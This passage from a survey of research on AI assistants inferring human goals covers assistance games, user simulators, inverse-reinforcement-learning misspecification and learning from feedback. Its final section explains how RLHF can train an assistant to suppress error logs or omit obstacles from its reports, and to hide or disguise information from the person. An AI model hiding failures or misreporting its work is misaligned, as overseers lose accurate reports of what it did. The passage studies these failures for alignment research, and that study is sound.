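| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
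| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000. PPO approximated Boltzmann rationality, so this is a poor result for the standard assumption, at least for predicting single moves.

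The imitators predict single moves best but build too slowly, because each small error takes them further from the situations in the recordings and the errors accumulate. Planning corrects this by steering the model back towards finishing the house, while the imitated predictions keep its moves human-like. The balance between the two needs tuning. When Laidlaw and colleagues let the search stray further from the imitator, the model built slightly faster than people but predicted their moves less well. Keeping the search closer improved the predictions, but the model had built only 65% of the house after ten minutes.

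They also trained a separate assistant with each of the eight partners and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reinforcement learners did worst.

### One broken block

Sixteen people then tested the AssistanceZero assistant that had practised with the best piKL model. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. They didn't know which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

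The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants most. In one game it had built the walls too tall. The person broke a single block, and the assistant broke the others at that height, although nobody had programmed a rule about walls. In its practice games, people rarely broke a block that belonged to the house, and the houses had level walls, so one broken block was presumably evidence that the whole row didn't belong. The packing assistant makes a similar inference when it sees one wrapped plate and wraps the next. Such inferences can be wrong. If the person had broken the block to make room for a window, the assistant might have taken down the wall around it.

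The comparison with imitation makes AssistanceZero look somewhat better than it should. The imitation-trained assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's moves without seeing the blueprint, and then learned to copy a human helper from only nine recorded games. This is a limited version of how companies train chatbots, and it leaves out RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would need people to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The participants also had a complete blueprint to work from, which someone packing a kitchen doesn't have.

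### A guarantee for a simpler game

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding a good strategy. The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove, about 63% of the best possible reward, is for a game with much shorter rounds. In each round, the person learns a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then learns the score, and the round ends.

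An assistant's strategy in this game is a table $S$ with one reply $a^R$ for each thing $a^H$ the person might do. Since the person knows the preference, they can pick whichever row of the table suits it best, so the table is worth

$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H,\, a^R) \in S} R(a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

With ten actions and ten replies there are $10^{10}$ tables, too many to try. But adding a row never lowers the value, and a row adds less when the table already has good rows, a property called submodularity. Fast methods for such problems reach at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value, which is the source of the 63% figure.

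The partners must also arrive at compatible strategies without agreeing on them. In the proof, the person works out a good joint plan from past preferences and rarely changes it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each of the person's actions and adapts quickly when the plan changes. Their total shortfall over $T$ rounds, measured against 63% of what the best fixed strategy achieves, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the partners start with a shared code, in which a series of the person's actions encodes a whole new table, the total shortfall grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

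The assistant needs no human model and no list of possible goals, which removes two of the main sources of error in this field. But the other requirements are strict. The person must also follow an algorithm, and the assistant must receive the true score after every round, unlike in the original assistance game. The person's preferences can't depend on what the assistant did earlier, so the result doesn't cover an assistant that shapes what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open what happens in a long task with one fixed goal, such as packing a kitchen or building a house.

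### Conversations with a hidden goal

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same training could work for language models. Messages would replace blocks, a language model would simulate a person with a task in mind, and another model, given the task, would evaluate the finished conversation.

Rewarding the whole conversation instead of each turn changes which response is best. Suppose the packing assistant has 20 turns and still believes with probability 0.7 that the person puts speed first. Packing a plate bare earns 0.62 on average and asking a question earns nothing, so a reward for single turns always favours packing. Over all 20 turns, an assistant that never asks and never learns earns 12.4 on average, while one that asks first and gets a clear answer earns 0.8 on each of the other 19 turns, or 15.2 in total.

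Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on this principle. For each answer the model might give, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The answer's reward was the average over these possible futures of

$$R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{judge}} - \min(\lambda n, 1)$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the result meets the user's hidden goal, $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and $n$ is its length in tokens. Looking two turns ahead was a good compromise between quality and cost.

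The trained model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In tests with simulated users, it solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% before training and 12.5% when a prompt told the original model to ask questions. The corresponding figures for coding were 13.0%, 9.3% and 11.0%. These gains were modest and started from a low base. Training had a larger effect on how often the model asked for clarification. In a separate test, it did so for 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also for 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

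In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three versions. The training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The version with the prompt was slower than the original model because it kept asking unnecessary questions. The trained model could also ask unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

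### Finding the turn that mattered

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which turns helped. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a critic, a second model that scores each turn during training using information the agent doesn't have. In the paper's coding tasks, the agent gets a rough description of a Python function and can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a simulated colleague who has the finished code. The agent succeeds only if its own version passes ten hidden tests. The critic also has access to the finished code, which helps it judge each turn. Similarly, a coach who knew about the breakfast plates could tell that "Do you need any of these tomorrow?" was the right question, even though the assistant had no way of knowing.

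The critic is a language model whose score for a turn $a$ of $L$ tokens is

$$A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid o, c, a_{<l})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid o, c, a_{<l})}$$

Here $o$ is the conversation so far, $c$ is the finished code, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it. Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that the turns of a successful conversation add up to a higher score than those of a failed one. The agent, which is never given $c$, then writes 16 possible replies at each turn and learns to prefer the half that the critic scores higher.

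Training with a critic that could see the finished code raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 22.4% to 40.4%, level with the much larger GPT-4o. Training on whole conversations without a critic reached 34.4%. When the critic couldn't see the finished code, the rate was only 31.2%, so access to this hidden information made the difference. However, the simulated colleague was unusually helpful because it was given the exact answer and only had to describe it.

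*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more difficult simulated user, who wants to plan a trip and reveals preferences only when the agent asks about the right thing or after several turns without progress. Even then, the user only hints at them. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. The leading models of mid-2025 uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking, and on average their answers satisfied all of the user's preferences only 20% of the time.

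When models could offer several options for each part of the trip and were scored on the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, although it uncovered even fewer preferences. An assistant can thus look helpful by offering enough options and leaving the person to choose.

A question can also be a good one even though the task fails afterwards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common training method, runs several conversations for the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If they all fail, the model learns nothing, even if one of them asked exactly the right question. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, add a reward for each turn that depends on how much the user's reply $o$ changed what the agent did next:

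$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid h, o, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid h, \varnothing, y_{<k})}$$

Here $h$ is the history before the reply, $y$ is the agent's next action, and $\varnothing$ is a placeholder that replaces the reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues used almost the same ratio to score the answer before a user's message; here it measures how useful the message was for the action after it. If the next action is a single token, and the packing assistant would wrap the next plate with probability 0.9 after hearing "yes, wrap them" and 0.3 without it, the question scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A question about the colour of the boxes scores zero if the answer doesn't affect the packing.

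A reply can change what the agent does without improving it, so the method gives this reward the most weight when all the conversations in a group score alike, and less as their scores diverge. Kong and colleagues also prove that success requires a minimum amount of information. For the assistant to identify the right one of two equally likely goals 90% of the time, these rewards must add up to at least 0.37 on average. The proof doesn't show that more information leads to more success, but the method did 14% to 16% better than other GRPO-based methods on three sets of tasks, one of which was the coding and web design tasks from *SWEET-RL*.

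### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

In most of this work a language model plays the user, just as PPO or piKL played the builder in Minecraft. The choice of simulated user matters here too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model several times, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model instructed to act like a person. Another started from the same model but was trained on real WildChat messages to write like a user.

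They then had 283 people write texts with two assistants side by side and choose the better answer at each turn. The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one that had practised with the imitator of real users won 58.1%.

In automatic tests, giving the role-playing model a variety of personalities and real opening messages helped but did not close the gap. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger imitator produced a better assistant. Those tests used other conversations from WildChat, which favours the imitator because it learned from WildChat users. The study with recruited writers did not give it that advantage, and the gain there was smaller.

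These results seem to contradict *CollabLLM*, whose assistant was trained with a role-playing model and still helped real people with the same kinds of writing. The two projects differed in the size of the assistant, the reward and how participants judged the assistant. Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator, so their result is better evidence of the simulator's effect. *CollabLLM* suggests that a crude simulator can be good enough with the right reward.

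Developers can check for this problem before they involve any people by testing the assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained with. A large drop in score is a sign that the assistant has learned to please its training partner. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user but only 72.9 with the imitator of real users. The assistant trained with the imitator scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two simulators.

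*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. In the study, 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop and talked to the same AI agent as 31 simulated customers. On a scale that combines behaviour, success rates and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

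Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote when playing the customer, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. An assistant trained with them gets little practice with vague or impatient people. Describing these differences in a simulator's prompt made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

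The automatic check of whether a task succeeded was no more reliable. When it recorded a failure, the people in the conversation considered the task a success 70.6% of the time. An assistant trained on that check would often receive no reward for work that satisfied the customer, although known faults in this set of tasks may explain some of the disagreement.

In the same study, UserLM-8B, which also learned from the users in WildChat, scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think such models are too weak at following instructions to play a complicated role. A model that imitates real users can therefore be a good partner for open-ended writing but a bad one when it has to pursue a particular goal.

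Real users are probably even harder to help than the people in this study, who had a sheet that told them what they wanted. A real user may not yet have thought about some preferences, such as breakfast.

The simulators fail in much the same ways as the human models in Minecraft. Role-playing models, like the reinforcement learners, pursue the goal too efficiently to be realistic, while imitators sound like people but stray from the goal. The best partner in Minecraft came from starting with imitation and using planning to keep it directed at the goal, and the same combination would be worth trying for simulated users.

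## When the assistant misjudges how people choose

An assistant that has practised with an unrealistic partner will misread real people, and watching them for longer may not help. People's choices depend on what they want and how well they pursue it, but the assistant sees only the choices. Suppose the person has wrapped every plate so far. They may value care over speed and be good at choosing what suits that goal. They could also want to finish quickly but be so bad at it that they always pick the slower option, or they could be wrapping mechanically without caring about the plates.

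Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$, the planner, is the rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ is what the person does, every pair with $p(R) = \pi$ explains it perfectly, and these three always do:

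| Person | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Perverse | picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

More observation can't separate them, because the proof already assumes that the assistant knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

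The Boltzmann formula hides this problem by ruling out negative values of beta. A care-first person with a beta of 2 wraps a plate with probability 0.77, and so does a speed-first person with a beta of −2. If the assistant considers both values of beta equally likely, its belief in care first stays at 0.30 however many plates the person wraps. It becomes sure that the person either puts care first and tends to act on that goal or puts speed first and tends to act against it, but it can't tell which.

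Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it favours the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and each pair in the table needs only a few lines more than that. A realistic description of a person needs much more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways their judgement of a price, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simplicity also doesn't separate a realistic pair from its exact opposite, $(-p, -R)$, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.

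The argument that realistic pairs are longer is informal, and the rest depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. But the part about opposites is hard to avoid, and counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. If an assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

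### What modest assumptions can settle

People judge each other's goals all the time, so they must be making assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he holds the one hand that beats hers. Most of us would settle the question by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, which works only if we assume that she doesn't act against her own goals.

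Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an assistant using the Boltzmann model will correctly identify the best behaviour, given enough data, if the person's best action is always their most likely one. This assumption is fairly weak, because the person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. It excludes the perverse person, whose worst action is the most likely, and the indifferent one, who should favour no action. If an assistant instead assumes that people always choose the best option, any departure from that assumption can mislead it.

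*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) found a similar limit in simulations. Performance got significantly worse when more than half of the feedback was wrong.

Habits can violate even this assumption. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the person has a habit of wrapping plates, which makes them wrap each plate with probability 0.77 whatever their goal. One wrapped plate then raises its belief that the person puts care first from 0.30 to only 0.40, and no number of wrapped plates can raise it above 0.46. Suppose the assistant then asks whether the person would rather finish early or avoid chips, and they answer as reliably as a person with a beta of 2. The answer "avoid chips" raises the belief from 0.46 to 0.74, because a habit of wrapping plates doesn't affect what people say about chips.

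Using several kinds of feedback therefore narrows the possibilities when each kind goes wrong for different reasons. It helps much less if the person wraps plates and says they value care for the same reason, namely that they think a careful person would do both. A truly perverse person would also give perverse answers, so the assistant still has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

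Recent work combines kinds of feedback in this way. *MAVRL* (2026) learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and its tests include simulated people whose choices are far noisier than assumed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects feedback across several environments to rule out more reward functions. This narrows the possible goals, but the method still relies on the Boltzmann formula for each kind of feedback and does not test whether the formula holds.

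### Small errors in the human model

Every model of how people choose is somewhat wrong, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that even a slightly wrong model can lead to a completely wrong goal. Suppose the person can cut any length of paper for a plate, and people who put speed first usually cut short pieces. Unknown to the assistant, these people also like lengths very close to 83 centimetres. When one of them cuts an 83-centimetre piece, the assistant wrongly concludes that the person puts care first. Its model was almost perfect, because the liking affects only a tiny range of lengths.

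The same construction works for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, and the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters can be more than half of the largest possible. But the person's quirk must affect exactly the actions that the assistant sees. Even a speed-first person with the quirk would rarely cut a piece that close to 83 centimetres, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

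They also prove a more hopeful result. If $\theta^*$ is the true set of reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the assistant's estimate, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's predictions $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations $s$ the person encounters. The number $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more clearly on the goal. Halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred goal.

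The result requires that once an action stops being best as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes best again. This natural-sounding assumption fails even on a grid of nine squares, where moving up can be best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the case where the assistant misjudges the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Their grid experiments use five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. With those settings, the formula allows a model error of up to 500 if the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.97. An error of just 1 would mean that the model typically gave the person's real moves about a third of their true probability.

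The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid, or who were still learning to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. In each case, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the inferred reward.

They then recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate these players stood in for the human, and they varied the assistant's model of the human from a near-perfect player to that program. The assistant inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as its model got closer to the program. This is encouraging, but the pad's position was the only unknown, and the models were improved by mixing in more of the correct model. A real attempt to improve a model of a person could fix one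 bias and introduce another.

### Why the theorems disagree

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close and still rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all behaviour the same way, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

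By this measure, the Boltzmann model can't guarantee that a small change in observed behaviour leads to a small error. A person who barely prefers care might wrap 51% of plates and one who barely prefers speed might wrap 49%, but their rankings are opposite. Confusing the two would do little harm to either person in this kitchen, since neither has a strong preference, so the theorem is somewhat less serious than it sounds.

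The theorem about discounting is more surprising. However small the assistant's error about the discount factor, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. To see why, suppose every state $s$ has a bonus $\Phi(s)$, and the person's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ includes the extra term

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For someone whose discount factor is exactly $\gamma$, these terms cancel over time and don't affect behaviour. If the assistant's discount factor is lower by 0.01, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ remains at each step. With bonuses of around 1,000, the remainder is about 10 points, compared with a difference of 0.6 between wrapping a plate and leaving it bare. A term that has no effect on the person's behaviour therefore dominates their reward function as the assistant calculates it. Skalse and Abate prove the same for small errors about how actions change the world.

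These are worst cases over every possible reward function, and few people have huge hidden bonuses that cancel at exactly one discount factor. The packing assistant considers only speed and care, so it would never infer such a reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid the problem if the set includes the true one. A builder must therefore choose between a small set that may leave out the person's goal and a large one in which small errors about how the person chooses can do more damage.

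Skalse and Abate also find that a wrong beta does no harm if the assistant has seen enough to know exactly how often the person makes each choice, because the error then changes only the scale of the rewards. But after one or two plates, beta affects how fast the assistant reaches a conclusion. In the packing example, beta determined whether one plate raised the belief to 0.59 or 0.99.

Developers can also let beta vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns the reward together with the annotators' reliability, which depends on context, and proves that the method converges. The method fixes in advance the form that people's errors can take, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats bias as depending on the particular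 answers a person is judging.

### When mistakes make people easier to read

A perfectly rational person is often harder to learn from than someone who sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who always makes the best choice wraps every plate whether their weight on care is 0.51 or 0.99. Someone with a beta of 2 wraps about 51% of plates if their weight is 0.51 and 88% if it is 0.99, so over many plates the assistant can infer how much they care from how often they make mistakes.

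Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to test how irrationality affects an assistant's ability to infer goals. They altered the standard equation for planning to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over chance events. When the assistant knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight made the person's goals easier to infer than rational behaviour did, in tests on 20 small random worlds. The comparison used the most helpful strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

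The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed drove off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference immediately.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability typically given to the true reward function | Similarity of the estimated and true weights (1 is a perfect match) |
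|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the assistant learned practically nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

The benefit disappears if the assistant doesn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' assistant treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with a worse estimate than it had before it saw any behaviour. In the packing example, suppose a care-first person is tired, stops thinking about tomorrow's breakages and leaves three plates bare. At a beta of 2, the probability the assistant assigns to the correct goal, care first, falls from 0.30 to 0.01.

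However, the model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an assistant that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once. Hong and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Shah and colleagues, which concluded that it is difficult to learn biases from demonstrations without prior knowledge of them.

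### People who are still finding out what they want

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. Suppose the person can pack each box by room or by weight. They know that packing by room is adequate, worth 0.5 a box, but packing by weight is new to them. It goes well (worth 1) for 70% of boxes and badly (worth 0) for the rest, so it averages 0.7. The person doesn't know this and starts out thinking that any success rate is equally likely.

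They try packing by weight, and the first box turns out badly, which happens 30% of the time. Their estimate of the success rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so they go back to packing by room. Since they never pack by weight again, they never find out that it was better. An assistant that treats choices as settled preferences sees one box packed by weight, followed by many packed by room. It concludes that the person likes packing by room and packs that way too, so they lose 0.2 on every box from then on.

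A better assistant would suggest packing the first ten boxes by weight before the person decides. The person would then wrongly prefer packing by room only if four or fewer of those boxes turned out well, which has a probability of about 5%. The assistant still doesn't know which method is better, but the person now has enough experience for their choice to be good evidence.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in general. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, the person suggests an option in each round, the assistant decides which one to use, and only the person sees the reward. The paper proves that copying the most frequent suggestion can leave both partners permanently stuck with the worse option, as in the packing example. An assistant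 can avoid this by occasionally trying every option, less and less often over time, provided the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far.

They also trained assistants in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward, compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person chose | Assistant knew how the person learned | Assistant assumed the person already knew the best option |
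|---|---|---|
| Usually the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| By a rule that researchers use to model human players | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| By a nearly optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In every row, assuming that the person already knew what they wanted gave worse results. But with the rule meant to resemble human players, even the assistant that assumed this helped, so the mistake may do less harm with real people than most of the table suggests. No real people took part, and the options stayed the same in every round.

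The person who switches after every failure learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help. The assistant can infer from each suggestion whether the last round went well, so it can do the learning for both of them. Together, they came close to the best result any simulated person achieved alone.

In another version, the assistant chose in each round whether to act or let the person act. It learned to try all the options first, then watch what the person chose, and finally use the option they seemed to prefer. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option, it skipped the first step.

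### Signs of each error

Signs that the assistant has misjudged how a person chooses sometimes appear during the task, and different errors need different remedies. The last two rows cover errors from earlier sections that are easy to confuse with the others.

| What is really happening | What the assistant may notice | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The person is less reliable than it assumed | its belief keeps swinging between goals, and it is confident each time | lower beta and wait for more evidence |
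| The person is following a habit | steady choices that conflict with what the person says they want | ask about the result, not the action |
| The person is short-sighted | choices that fit their stated goals only when the results come soon | mention the later result and see whether the choice changes |
| The person is still learning what they want | choices that change after good or bad results, mostly early on | suggest untried options and give later choices more weight |
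| A feature is missing | exceptions that involve the same kind of object | ask what is different about those objects |
| The person was working, not teaching | certainty after one action, followed by a correction | treat the action as ordinary work |

Unreliability and learning look alike at first because both make choices inconsistent. The assistant can tell them apart by checking what came before each change. If the person switches methods mainly after a box turns out badly, they are probably learning. If they switch just as often after good boxes, a lower beta is the better explanation. Lowering beta for someone who is learning would be a mistake because it gives less weight to all their choices, including later ones that reflect what they have learned.

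Habits are the hardest to notice. If the person wraps every plate out of habit and says nothing, a model that assumes they prioritize care will predict their choices as well as a model that accounts for the habit. The packing assistant should ask about the plates at least once, even if it has predicted every choice correctly.

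## When the assistant can influence the feedback it learns from

A person's habits, slips and short-sightedness would distort their feedback to any assistant, but the assistant can also distort that feedback. Suppose an assistant chips a plate while packing someone's dishes. It could hide the damage by taping the box shut before the person looks inside, win their goodwill by complimenting their taste in crockery, or change what they want by convincing them that chips don't matter. Each of these makes approval more likely, even if the assistant has no plan to mislead anyone. Training that strengthens whatever came before an approval will strengthen these behaviors along with good packing.

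### Work the person cannot see

People who rate an AI system often see only part of its work. A chatbot user reads the answer but not the web pages behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. Let $s$ be what happened, $o(s)$ what the person sees of it, and $B$ their belief about what happened, given what they see. If $G$ is the true value of a course of events, RLHF learns to maximise

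$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

which is the value of what the person thinks happened.

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The person judges the work from a log. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10, but a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5 because the person would rather know about it.

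An honest attempt is worth 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, or 3.5 on average, and a person reading the log values it correctly. An attempt that hides errors is worth only 3 on average. But when it fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, and the person thinks it equally likely that the assistant failed or never tried. They value that log at −2, halfway between −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for not trying, so hiding errors looks worth 4.5 on average. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, unless the person is more than 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA means a hidden failure.

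Suspicion has its own cost, as another of their examples shows. Here the assistant installs the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can produce a long log to prove that it worked. Python is worth 1, NumPy adds 5, a visible failure costs 1, and half of all attempts succeed. If reading the long log costs the person 1, the average values are:

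| | True value | Value to a person 90% sure that silence means success | Value to a person 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install it with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't install it | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Neither person gets the quiet installation that would serve them best, because the trusting person rewards an assistant that never attempts the installation, and the suspicious person rewards one that wastes their time proving that it did the work.

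Lang and colleagues call the two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better by making people overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best assistant's. In overjustification, it makes people underestimate its work less than they would underestimate the best assistant's, but does worse work as a result. They prove that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and no randomness in what the person sees. It also assumes that the person doesn't know the assistant's policy, because someone who knew exactly how often it hides failures would take them into account.

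One possible repair is to give the learning algorithm a correct model of what the person can see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. The corrected version chose the right action in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA case described above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can't infer from the person's choices how they would value each kind of installation separately. It may wrongly infer that the person places a high value on successful installations with error messages suppressed.

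Current models do leave out bad news. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A person who sees only part of the work would reward this kind of omission, but the tests don't establish that such rewards caused it.

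### Hiding things for the person's benefit

An assistance game removes the assistant's incentive to fake success. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a software example in which the best assistant turns error messages on. The paper also proves that an assistant with exactly the right goal may have reason to interfere with the person's observations, which it defines as giving them less information than the assistant could have given with the same effect on the task.

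The assistant may know something it can't tell the person. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with their other software. If it can't send a message, its best move is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. A person who knows the assistant does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. Someone who doesn't know loses information, although they still end up with a version that works.

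Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it can communicate freely, or if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. They caution that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so they expect some interference even from assistants that can talk.

An assistant may also hide things to find out what the person wants. In the paper's example, the assistant will later have to choose between two types of computer for the person, but both computers on offer now are the same type. It disguises one of them as the other type and watches which one the person picks. The packing assistant could similarly pretend that the paper is running out, to see which plates the person would still wrap. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide things when the person can simply state their preferences, although it would have to interrupt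 them to ask.

The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. A person has to choose between two settings, one of which is better by either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A summary shows which setting is better, and the full manual also shows by how much. With the summary, the person expects a difference of 4, so at a beta of 1 they choose correctly 98% of the time and gain 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% when it is 1, and their average gain falls to 3.86.

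This is a weak argument for hiding the manual, because the advantage is small and comes entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that people are careless when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, which is plausible, but their calculation doesn't account for length.

They then simulated a person choosing among five products, where the person and the assistant could see different information about the products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for the person. When the assistant had no information of its own, each product it hid made the result worse.

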